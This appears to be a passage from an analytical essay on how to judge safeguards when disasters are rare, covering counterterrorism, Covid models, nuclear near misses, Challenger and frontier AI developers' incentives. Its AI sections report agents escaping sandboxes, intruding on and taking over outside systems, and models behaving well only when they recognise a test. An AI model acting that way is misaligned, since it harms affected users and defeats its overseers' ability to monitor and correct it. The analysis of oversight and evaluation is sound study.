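In 2011, Mueller and Stewart put the extra security spending at $75 billion a year and assumed that it lowered an attack's chance of success by 45 percentage points. For attacks like the failed car bombing of Times Square in 2010, which might have done $100 million of damage, the spending would be justified only if there would otherwise have been 1,667 a year, or more than four a day.

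The same formula gives very different answers for larger attacks.

| Damage from one attack | Attacks needed to justify the spending |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | About five every six years |
| $5 trillion | One every 30 years |

The first three rows make the spending look excessive, because few people believe the country would suffer attacks on that scale so often without it. Someone who fears a nuclear explosion in a large city might find the last row plausible. The method can't settle who is right, because it doesn't estimate how likely any attack is. But each side has to state a number, and a minister defending the budget has to say which attacks it is supposed to prevent and how many.

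The 45-point reduction is also an assumption. If the spending lowered the chance of success by only 9 points, every figure in the table would be five times as high. The damage figures, however, may leave out harms such as fear or a war fought in response, and including those would lower the figures in the table. Van Um and Pisoiu count the pair's work among the very few studies of counterterrorism that use a counterfactual.

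### Modelling what would have happened

Epidemiologists can sometimes directly estimate what would have happened without prevention, because they know a lot about how diseases spread. In June 2020 a team led by Seth Flaxman at Imperial College London published such an estimate in *Nature* for the first wave of Covid-19 in eleven European countries. They worked backwards from recorded deaths to estimate how the number of people infected by each infected person changed over time. They attributed those changes to government measures, such as school closures and lockdowns, based on when each measure began.

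"Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe" (Flaxman et al., 2020) estimated that lockdowns and other measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020. This figure is the number of deaths its model predicted without the measures minus the number it predicted with them. The paper attributed most of the reduction in transmission to lockdowns.

That result depends on what people would have done without government orders. The model assumed that they would have carried on as before, although many had begun to stay at home before any lockdown. This assumption matters a great deal because infections multiply. If 1,000 people are infected and each infected person infects 3.8 others, the fifth round of transmission alone produces about 790,000 new infections. If people's own caution halves that number to 1.9, the fifth round produces about 25,000.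 A twofold change in the assumption therefore produces a 32-fold change in the harm that the measures seem to have prevented. Flaxman's team acknowledged that people would have changed their behaviour anyway, and that their estimate of deaths without the measures was therefore too high.

In 2021 Vincent Chin, John Ioannidis and two colleagues compared this model with another that the Imperial researchers had used for the United States, in which transmission depended on how much people moved around. When they applied both to Europe, lockdown was the most effective measure according to the first model but had little or no benefit according to the second. The second model gave this result because transmission had usually fallen a long way before lockdown began. It also fitted the data better by the statistical measures they used.

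Both models are consistent with people having slowed the epidemic by meeting less often. They differ on how much of this the law caused, so the comparison doesn't show that staying at home was pointless. People may also have changed their movements in response to government warnings, which makes the law's effect hard to separate from that of voluntary choices. Two respectable models gave such different results even with data from thousands of deaths a day, so a model of a catastrophe that has never happened deserves much less trust.

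### Which methods survive secrecy and rare events?

The table compares what each method needs with the two conditions that make prevention hardest to judge.

| Method | What it needs | When information is secret | When attacks are rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | Many events, a clear starting date and something to compare with | Works if the events and the measure are public | Fails, because there are too few events |
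| Systematic review | Several sound, independent studies | Misses secret evaluations | Fails if the studies it combines had too few events |
| Covert testing | Permission to attack and realistic testers | Works, but outsiders may never see the results | Works, because the testers supply the attempts |
| Audit of claimed successes | Full access to files and an independent auditor | Works if the auditor can read the files and publish a verdict | Works case by case, but misses deterred attacks |
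| Break-even analysis | Costs, likely damage and an assumed effect | Works with a published budget | Works, but the answer depends on the worst attack considered |
| Modelled counterfactual | A well-tested model of how the harm arises | Works if the data are public | Fails, because there is too little data to test the model |

Covert tests and audits are the best sources of direct evidence about a safeguard when attacks are rare. Both require the cooperation of the organisation being examined, or a law that compels it. In the American cases, the public learned the airport figures only through a news report, and the Board examined the telephone programme only after Snowden had exposed it. An organisation that controls its own tests can also publish the ones it passes and withhold the rest. Outsiders who hear of no failed tests therefore need to know how many tests were run and who decided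 which results to release.

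## What do near misses say about disasters that have not happened?

Near misses, like covert tests, can substitute for real attacks, but nobody has to arrange them. In most hazardous industries near misses are far more common than disasters, so an observer can learn how often they occur long before the first disaster.

### Ten near misses and no disaster

Suppose a plant has had ten near misses and no disaster, and each near miss had a one in a hundred chance of becoming a disaster. The chance that at least one of the ten would have done so is

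1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

The plant therefore had a 90.4% chance of having no disasters. A perfectly safe plant would have had a 100% chance, so the absence of disasters hardly distinguishes the two. The near misses show that this plant was not perfectly safe, because a perfectly safe plant would have had none.

Near misses can also be used to estimate how often disasters will happen. If all ten occurred in one year, the 95% interval for their yearly rate is about 5 to 18. If there is one disaster for every hundred near misses, that means one disaster every 5 to 21 years on average. If we knew only that the year had no disasters, the rule of three would give an upper limit of three disasters a year and no lower limit.

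This precision depends on the assumed one in a hundred.

| Chance that a near miss becomes a disaster | Chance of at least one disaster in ten near misses | Average wait for a disaster, at ten near misses a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 100 years |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 10 years |
| 1 in 20 | 40% | 2 years |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 1 year |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 10 weeks |

The ten escapes make the figure in the last row very hard to believe, but they barely distinguish one in 1,000 from one in 100, since they are only 1.1 times as likely under the first as under the second. To tell which of those is right, someone has to work out what kept each near miss from becoming a disaster, because counting escapes won't settle it.

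### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has looked for accident precursors, events that could have been part of a chain leading to reactor core damage. Plants must by law report any failure of a safety function. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, notes that the NRC also keeps inspectors at every plant, so it would soon notice a missing report, and calls compliance "virtually absolute".

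Analysts use a computer model of the nuclear plant, mark the equipment that actually failed as "failed", and calculate the chance that enough else would have gone wrong to damage the core. In an invented example, a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. If the other generator fails 5% of the time, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in 20% of those cases, the near miss had a 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% chance of damaging the core.

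According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The NRC lists 57 significant precursors, the first in 1969 and the last in 2002. In the worst, at Browns Ferry in 1975, an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables, and the fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. The NRC puts the chance of core damage in that event at 40%. It puts the chance at 30% for a 1978 event at Rancho Seco, where faulty instruments showed enough water in a steam generator that was running dry.

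If the 57 estimates are right and the events were independent, there was a 71% chance that at least one of them would end in core damage. Without Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, the figure falls to 31%. A risk estimate based on many near misses can therefore depend heavily on judgements about a couple of them. Similarly, the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) attributes about 65% of the total risk from 74 precursors in 2015–2024 to two of them.

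The list of 57 leaves out the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island because the core was damaged. The 57 probabilities add up to about 1.1 expected accidents, and the country had one. This match is encouraging, though a single accident can't confirm the method. The NRC also says its simplified calculations before 1992 may have overstated some risks, and its early screening probably missed some precursors.

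Precursors can also show where the next accident may come from. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the core melted. Until then, no one could have detected the problem from the absence of core damage at such plants.

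The NRC's analysts estimated from precursors that the rate of severe core damage was 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969–1979 and 0.16 per 1,000 for 1980–1981, after the agency had ordered many changes. By the rule of three, a hundred reactors would have to run for about 190 years without core damage to show that the rate was no higher than 0.16 per 1,000. Using precursors, the analysts could estimate the rate within a few years, but only by relying on models of how the plants would behave.

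Sattison warns against using the programme's reports to judge long-term trends, because the selection rules and models changed so often. But the NRC found no significant increase in precursors over the past decade, and took this as a sign that the plants' risk management and its own oversight remain effective. A flat trend could have other causes, such as better equipment, but 74 events are at least a better basis for the claim than zero accidents. The same data also give reason for concern, because 16 precursors in the latest three years involved failed emergency generators, which equals the highest three-year total on record.

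### Did the last barrier hold, or did the earlier ones fail?

In February 1983, both automatic shutdown breakers at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to open, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand within seconds. The earlier barriers failed but the last one held, so both the plant's owner and a critic could cite the event in their favor. It doesn't show on its own how safe the plant was.

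A near miss is easier to interpret if we know how many threats there were. Suppose a system has three independent barriers, each designed to stop nine threats out of ten, and one threat gets past two of them before the third stops it. If there have been 100 threats, the designers should have expected about one to get that far. If there have been only five, the chance of any getting that far was about 5%, so the first two barriers are probably worse than their designers claimed. In either case, the third barrier's one success is only weak evidence that it is reliable. An observer who knew nothing else about it would give it a two in three chance of stopping the next threat, using the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of threats it has stopped without a failure.

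The kind of barrier that finally prevented the disaster also matters. Engineers can estimate how often a barrier will fail if they designed it for that purpose and have tested it many times. At Browns Ferry, the fire disabled the emergency system, so the crew cooled the reactor with pumps that weren't part of it. Their success shows that they were resourceful, but it is a poor reason to trust the plant's safety design. If a disaster was avoided only because the wind changed, no barrier prevented it.

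Finally, somebody has to understand why the earlier barriers failed. Three days after the first failure at Salem, the same breakers failed again. Catching a second such failure improves an operator's record, but it also suggests that the plant is less safe.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets after the rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint failed. Gas had also eroded O-rings or leaked past them on earlier flights, but all 24 previous shuttle missions had returned safely.

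The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The shuttle's 24 safe flights could hardly settle this disagreement. The chance of such a record was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so it was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate. But Feynman pointed out that a rocket as reliable as the managers believed would produce a string of perfect flights, while a more dangerous one would show troubles and near failures, as the shuttle had many times.

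He applied similar reasoning to the main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. Since new faults were still appearing, he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more in the next 250,000 seconds, or about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. This was a rough guess, and some failures would not have destroyed the shuttle, but he based it on evidence that the managers had ignored in their estimate.

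NASA officials had found the damage to the O-rings reassuring. On one flight, a ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and they called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because its designers never meant the beam to crack. The rings weren't supposed to erode either, and nobody understood why the damage varied between flights. The erosion was sometimes twice what NASA's formula predicted.

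The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how this happened. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to accept departures from their own standards as routine. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers responded to the O-ring problem with repairs that seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". A second O-ring, the last barrier, had stopped the gas each time, and NASA waived its own requirements rather than stop flying to redesign the joint.

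Vaughan is more forgiving than Feynman, who thought that officials had fooled themselves. In *System Effects*, she observes that many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so O-ring erosion didn't look like the danger signal that it seemed to be after the accident. She says the same of the foam debris that led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Near misses are hard to learn from if every flight produces dozens of anomalies, because counting them is little help and engineers must decide which ones could kill the crew. Still, Feynman judged the erosion by whether anyone could explain it, which didn't require hindsight, since nobody could explain it before the launch.

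NASA later recalculated the risks of the early shuttle flights using what it had learned from the whole program. According to a news report reproduced by collectSPACE, a website on space history, the chance of disaster was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. If those figures are right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only about 7%, so NASA's clean record was mostly luck and even the engineers had been too optimistic.

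### Why a lucky escape feels like a success

Experiments suggest that NASA's managers were not unusual. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. Each participant read a version in which the manager's decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

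In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses change what people do next. All the participants in one experiment saw the same data on how often equipment had failed, but only one group also read a paragraph about a near miss. That group felt safer and was more likely to choose the riskier option.

Feeling slightly safer after a near miss can be rational. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a manoeuvre fails 10% or 40% of the time, which makes the average risk 25%. After one near miss, the probability that the lower figure is correct rises to 60%, and the average risk falls to 22%. But this calculation treats the near miss as an ordinary success. If the near miss also revealed an unexpected weakness, the estimated risk should probably go up.

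The lesson people draw from a near miss may depend on how they see it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used scenarios such as a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen became complacent, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. Both descriptions fit the same event, so an organisation that reports its own near misses can influence the public's response by choosing between them, without saying anything false.

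### What kept the AI incidents of 2026 small?

Safeguards ended some of the AI incidents of 2026. OpenAI's monitoring caught the sandbox escape of 20 September. Gemini stopped its own intrusions, which counts as a safeguard if Google's training reliably makes it stop in such cases, and as luck if it could just as easily have continued.

In other cases an outsider raised the alarm, as Hugging Face did. The agents there reached only a little customer content. The incident would look much less serious if a security control blocked them from reaching the rest than if they didn't need it.

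Chance seems to have limited the harm at DSEwiki, where the agents took over a site with almost no visitors rather than, say, a hospital's appointment system. At the Australian portal, OpenAI noticed nothing for weeks, so its monitoring can't have restrained the agent. Either the portal's own defences restrained it or the agent had no reason to do harm.

If each of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit had a one in a hundred chance of becoming a disaster, there was a 20% chance that at least one would. For the 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI, the figure is 55%. At one in a thousand, the figures are about 2% and 8%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and these calculations treat the incidents as independent, though some shared a cause. A score like the NRC's would require a model of what prevents an agent's escape from leading to serious harm, and agents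 change too quickly for anyone to have checked such a model against long experience.

### When nobody would be left to keep the record

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates of the most extreme risks are distorted because only survivors can record disasters. Scientists estimate the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars partly from how often such events have happened. But if one of them had wiped out humanity or its ancestors, no scientists would exist to count it, so the historical frequency of such catastrophes is systematically too low. The "anthropic shadow" consists of the possible catastrophes that no observer could find in their own past.

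Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is either 10% or 0.1% per century. Humanity would have a 35% chance of surviving ten centuries in the first case and a 99% chance in the second. But anyone alive to look back will see ten centuries without such a catastrophe in either case. Given that someone is there to observe it, the record has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so the observer can't use it to tell which case is true.

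*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* disputes the claim that something like survivorship bias distorts the historical record. One way to see the objection is that survival is itself evidence. Humanity was 2.8 times as likely to survive the ten centuries if the risk was low than if it was high, so someone who began undecided should now be 74% confident that it was low. The calculation in the previous paragraph gave a different answer because it assumed survival from the start.

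The dispute is about which fact counts as the evidence. An investor who reads a list of funds that are still trading learns nothing from their survival, because the list leaves out the funds that collapsed. But an investor who put money in one fund ten years ago and finds it still trading has learned something about that fund. If the universe contains many inhabited planets, observers will exist on some of them however high the risk is, so the fact that somebody survived is not evidence about the risk. The fact that humanity survived is evidence if humanity resembles the fund chosen in advance. Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that the investor could have watched the fund collapse, whereas nobody could have observed humanity's failure to survive. Philosophers still disagree about how people should reason from their own existence.

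For near misses, the disagreement matters much less. Suppose near misses arrive as a Poisson process, with an average of m over some period, and each has a chance q of killing everyone. Among the histories that leave survivors, the average number of near misses is

m × (1 − q).

If q is 1%, survivors see 99% as many near misses as they would without the shadow. If q is 50%, they see half as many, and if q is 100%, they see none. Survivors can therefore learn about an extinction risk by counting events that would rarely have become fatal. They can also look for evidence in places where no observer had to survive, as astronomers do when they count craters on the Moon.

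A second objection is that the bias, even if real, may be too small to change the practical conclusion. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated that if natural causes had a one in 14,000 chance of ending our species each year, its chance of surviving the roughly 200,000 years it has existed would be less than one in a million. They thought survivorship bias was unlikely to affect this upper bound on natural risk. But they did not say the same of dangers that our ancestors never faced, because 200,000 years without a nuclear war is not evidence of how well anyone prevents one.

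## How far do the counterterrorism models carry over to frontier AI?

An AI developer is in much the same position as the government in the counterterrorism models. Both know more than anyone else about a danger, decide how to respond, and want outsiders to approve. But the developer also builds the model it has to keep safe, whereas a government seldom creates the terrorists it guards against.

### Who plays which part

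| Part in the model | Counterterrorism | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows most about the threat | The government, from secret intelligence | The developer, from its own tests and logs |
| Who chooses the safeguards | The government | The developer, within whatever limits the law sets |
| Who judges, and how | Voters, at elections | Customers by buying, investors by funding, regulators by making rules, courts by imposing liability, and voters indirectly |
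| Who or what causes the harm | Terrorists | People who misuse models, and sometimes the models themselves |
| What the judges see | Security measures and attacks | Published policies, refused requests and disclosed incidents |

The largest difference is that governments answer to voters, who can punish them for harm to anyone, while AI developers answer to customers, who mostly care about harm to themselves. A travel agency that uses a chatbot to answer emails will suffer if the chatbot gives bad advice. If the same model helps a stranger make a virus, the agency is no worse off than everybody else. Customers therefore press developers to fix common faults but hardly press them to prevent catastrophes. Regulators and courts can consider harm to everyone, but they depend heavily on what developers tell them.

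The source of the harm also differs. Fear of arrest deters some hijackers, so a checkpoint can prevent attacks even if its screeners perform poorly. In most of the 2026 incidents, AI agents overstepped their limits without a criminal directing them, and nobody knows whether anything like deterrence works on an AI agent.

### What carries over

Like intelligence agencies, AI developers keep secret much of what they know about the threat. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A company therefore has a commercial reason to withhold facts that an intelligence agency could safely publish.

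Developers may also favour safeguards that people can see. Anyone can watch a chatbot refuse a dangerous request, but outsiders can't watch a developer monitor a model in training. Bueno de Mesquita's model of visible and hidden defences would therefore predict too little spending on monitoring. The incidents of 2026 fit this prediction, since most began in training or testing. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all internal uses in which models have access to tools, and says the Hugging Face attack showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. But OpenAI may have monitored less before the attack because it overestimated its sandboxes, rather than because the public couldn't see the monitoring.

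People who want to misuse AI can switch methods, as hijackers did. If one chatbot refuses a request, they can try another, or download a model and run it without any filter. The refusal keeps the incident off the first company's record, but it may not prevent the harm. A company's count of blocked requests can therefore overstate how much harm the company prevents.

Finally, developers claim credit for quiet, as Altman did in 2025 when he cited OpenAI's track record.

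### The developer makes the hazard and reports on it

If a new model would cause ten incidents a year without safeguards and one with them, the developer can truthfully claim to have prevented nine. But the release still added one incident, because there would have been none without the model. A government that stops nine out of ten terrorist attacks doesn't face this objection. Anyone assessing a developer's claim that things would have been worse without its safeguards should also consider what would have happened if it had not released the model.

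A developer has mixed motives when it describes how dangerous its models are. In the earlier signalling example, a government gained when voters thought the threat was high, so voters knew to discount its warnings. A developer that calls its model dangerous also advertises how capable it is, which may attract customers and investors. But the same warning may bring regulation, which gives the developer a reason to play the danger down. An outsider who doesn't know which motive is stronger can't tell which way to adjust the developer's claims.

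A developer also has more control than a government over what the public learns. In Di Lonardo's model of hawks and doves, the voter always learns whether an attack occurred. But the public may learn of an AI agent's escape only if the developer reports it. The absence of reports is therefore partly the developer's choice and can't serve as an independent check on its other choices.

### Old signals and new models

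In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe a "type shift" problem. Signalling models usually assume that a state's type is fixed, but its leaders and their aims can change. A signal that was honest when sent may therefore fail to reassure anyone about the future.

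A developer's type can change even if its staff and their intentions do not, because each new model may have abilities that the old safeguards can't handle. Suppose outsiders are 90% confident that a developer's safeguards are adequate. Suppose also that each release has a one in four chance of making the existing evidence irrelevant, in which case confidence should return to 50%. After one release, it should be

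0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%.

After four releases, it should be about 63%. A government that proves its competence early in a four-year term can rely on that proof for much longer than a developer that releases several models a year.

### Reputations that developers share

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains how a shared reputation can weaken safety. Customers can observe the reputation of a firm or an industry more easily than the quality of a single product, so a firm that takes few precautions benefits from its competitors' higher standards.

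Suppose a serious accident at any of five developers would cause 100 units of lost trust, shared equally among them. A precaution that costs 15 units would lower one developer's chance of an accident by 30 percentage points. This would save the industry 30 units but the developer only 6, so the developer has no reason to pay for it. Liability can restore some of the incentive. For example, California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI alone would pay any penalty.

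The paper argues that customers can already judge everyday reliability fairly well, because researchers publish tests of how often chatbots invent facts and reviewers document faults in the code chatbots write. It found no evidence about rare, severe accidents, because none had happened.

When developers use similar safety methods, each one's record is also evidence about the others. Suppose five developers use the same form of sandbox, which has a 50% chance of being sound. Each developer has a 5% chance of an incident in a year if the sandbox is sound and a 40% chance if it is not. An incident at one developer lowers the probability that the sandbox is sound from 50% to 11%, and the other four have as much reason to worry as the one that had the incident. A clean year at one developer raises the probability only to 61%, while a clean year at all five raises it to 91%. So a company can't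 use its own clean record to dismiss its competitors' incidents unless it can show that its methods are different.

### When a model can recognise a test

A metal detector works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is in a test "evaluation awareness". They found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish tests from real use well above chance, and evaluators still regarded this as a problem in 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists it among the reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Apollo evaluates models itself, so it has an interest in wider access, but that doesn't affect whether its reasoning is sound.

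Suppose a safe model behaves well in 99% of tests. An unsafe model behaves well in every test it recognises as a test, but in only 20% of the rest.

| How often the unsafe model recognises a test | Chance that it behaves well | Likelihood ratio of good behaviour | Belief that the model is safe, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 4.95 | 83% |
| Half the time | 60% | 1.65 | 62% |
| Nine times in ten | 92% | 1.08 | 52% |
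| Always | 100% | 0.99 | 50% |

If an unsafe model nearly always recognises a test, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, much as a year without attacks is weak evidence that counterterrorism works when the threat is low. Running more tests may not help much, because the model may recognise them all from the same clue.

A failed test is still informative. If the unsafe model recognises nine tests in ten, it fails 8% of all tests, compared with 1% for the safe model. One failure would therefore lower the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 11%, so a developer that announces a failure gives outsiders much more information than one that announces a pass.

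The undercover tests at American airports were useful because the screeners didn't know which passengers were testers. AI evaluators can try to get the same benefit by making tests more realistic or by studying records of real use. They can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which sometimes mentions the possibility of a test. OpenAI now measures how reliably its monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, since cheating is harder to catch when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it.

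### What customers and the press can enforce

The counterterrorism models rely on elections to discipline the government. Game theorists have begun to study what might discipline AI developers instead.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety. It then bargains with each firm over a fee, and the firms decide how much safety training to add themselves. Accidents cost the firms money but not the developer, which benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model.

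Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. The developer, however, may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. For example, suppose extra safety training would cost it 6 units and save its customers 10. If bargaining gives the developer half the savings, it would receive only 5, so it doesn't do the training. A legal minimum standard would raise spending on safety, although a very strict one might drive the developer out of the market.

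Tsoy's assumption that a developer suffers no direct damage to its reputation looks doubtful after the Hugging Face attack, but he finds a similar result when the developer is liable for accidents. The more serious limitation is that he excludes catastrophic risks and assumes the chance of an accident falls smoothly as the developer collects more safety data. The model therefore describes the harms that customers are already best able to notice.

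*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the press could make developers act safely without government help. In its model, developers make either safe or unsafe products. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, pay for advice from a news outlet that investigates, or follow a free outlet that guesses. Over time, developers and users copy the most successful strategies.

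In one version, a developer earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs 0.1. If all users follow an outlet that judges developers correctly with probability q, a safe developer earns 0.4q − 0.1 per user and an unsafe one earns 0.4(1 − q). The safe developer earns more only if q is above 62.5%.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that the press could sustain safe development under a wide range of conditions, but not if its information was too unreliable or if investigation or safety cost too much. The outcome also depended on the initial mix of strategies. Of the more than a million starting mixes they ran, 38.6% ended with every developer making unsafe products and no user adopting any. In a version of the model where developers and users occasionally tried a strategy at random, the population could escape from that outcome.

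In the model, safety rose and fell in cycles even where the press succeeded. Once investigations had made most products safe, users stopped paying for the investigations and adopted every product. Unsafe developers then took advantage of users until investigations became worth paying for again.

The users in the model worry only about products that harm them personally, each follow a single outlet, and face no biased reporting. The model also assumes that an outlet can find out whether a developer is safe without waiting for an incident. This is reasonable for errors like the advice to put glue on pizza, which Google's AI search gave in 2024 and Google corrected after the press ridiculed it, but less so for safeguards against rare disasters.

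Suppose an outlet has only the public record and recommends every developer that has had a quiet year. In the first example, the chance of a quiet year was 95% with working safeguards and 80% without. A safe developer would then earn 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.28 per user, and an unsafe one 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Unsafe development would pay better, so the press can't discipline developers just by reporting who has a clean record.

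### Which steps would a careless developer avoid?

If a clean record can't distinguish careful developers from careless ones, their actions might. As with a government's signals, the action must cost a careless developer too much to be worth imitating. Suppose trust is worth 10 units to either developer. If a step costs a careful developer 6 units and a careless one 14, only the careful one will take it. Publishing a policy that costs either of them 1 unit doesn't distinguish them, because both will do it.

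By December 2025, METR had found twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. All twelve described how the company might revise its policy.

Such a policy takes little effort to write, but breaking it could have serious consequences for the developer. Patell and Guest use the established term "tying hands" for a promise that leaves whoever makes it worse off if they break it. A careless developer is more likely to break the promise, so it has more to lose by making it. In California, SB 53 adds to the consequences by requiring large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. However, a developer can avoid the consequences by rewriting the policy first.

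In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A careless company might do this to escape an inconvenient promise, though it would have no need to if it expected nobody to enforce the pledge. A careful company might also do it if it believed that its rivals would carry on and that a pause by one company would achieve little, or if it preferred withdrawing a promise openly to breaking it. The removal is therefore weak evidence about how careful Anthropic is, but it does show that outsiders should not have treated the pledge as binding.

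The White House accord of September 2026 required even less of the companies that signed it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes it as a single page with four safety measures, including independent evaluation, and notes that it didn't specify how evaluators should work. It was voluntary, so signing was about as easy for careless companies as for careful ones. Either kind might sign to please the president or to make binding rules less likely. When nearly every leading company signs, the signature doesn't distinguish any of them, though a refusal might have been informative.

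### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the sandbox escape of 20 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses.

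The pause produced real repairs, but it lasted less than two weeks. A careless developer might have done the same, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits and official investigations. The pause would have been a stronger signal if OpenAI had promised not to resume until outsiders had confirmed the repairs. Suppose a developer loses 2 units for each week of lost training, and would need three weeks to satisfy inspectors if it is careful and seven if it is careless. The careful developer would then lose 6 units and the careless one 14. OpenAI made no such promise and decided for itself when to resume. METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study AI safety, reported in October that they had found other weaknesses in its internal systems and had not verified the company's fixes.

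OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. The cancellation probably cost OpenAI more than the pause did, and the company revealed a failure it could have kept to itself.

But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. It said the model had fallen short at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Businesses don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions, so even a developer that cared only about sales might have waited. Because GPT-6.1 was an update, OpenAI still had the previous Astra to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months. It was also raising money at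 a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and another scandal could have put investors off.

If a careful developer would shelve such a model 80% of the time and a careless one 40%, the decision should raise an observer's belief that OpenAI is careful from 50% to 67%. That is a larger increase than most years without reported incidents would justify. The figure would be lower if OpenAI could have made its tests easier to pass, because a developer that chooses its own pass mark can lower it to avoid the consequences of failure, and outsiders might not notice.

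### Letting evaluators in

The offers to admit outside evaluators come closest to meeting the cost condition, because evaluators are more likely to find something damaging at a careless company. Suppose hosting evaluators costs any developer 4 units, plus 20 more if they publish a damaging finding. If they publish one 10% of the time at a careful developer and 50% of the time at a careless one, the expected cost is 6 units for the careful developer and 14 for the careless one.

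The signal weakens if the developer can keep findings from the public.

| Share of damaging findings that reach the public | Expected cost to a careful developer | Expected cost to a careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 14 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 12 |
| 60% | 5.2 | 10 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 8 |

If trust is worth 10 units, a careless developer avoids inviting evaluators only when more than 60% of damaging findings would reach the public. Below that level, it can safely invite them too, so an invitation no longer shows that a developer is careful.

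The value of the offers therefore depends largely on who controls the evaluators' reports, which is still in dispute. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have editorial independence. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

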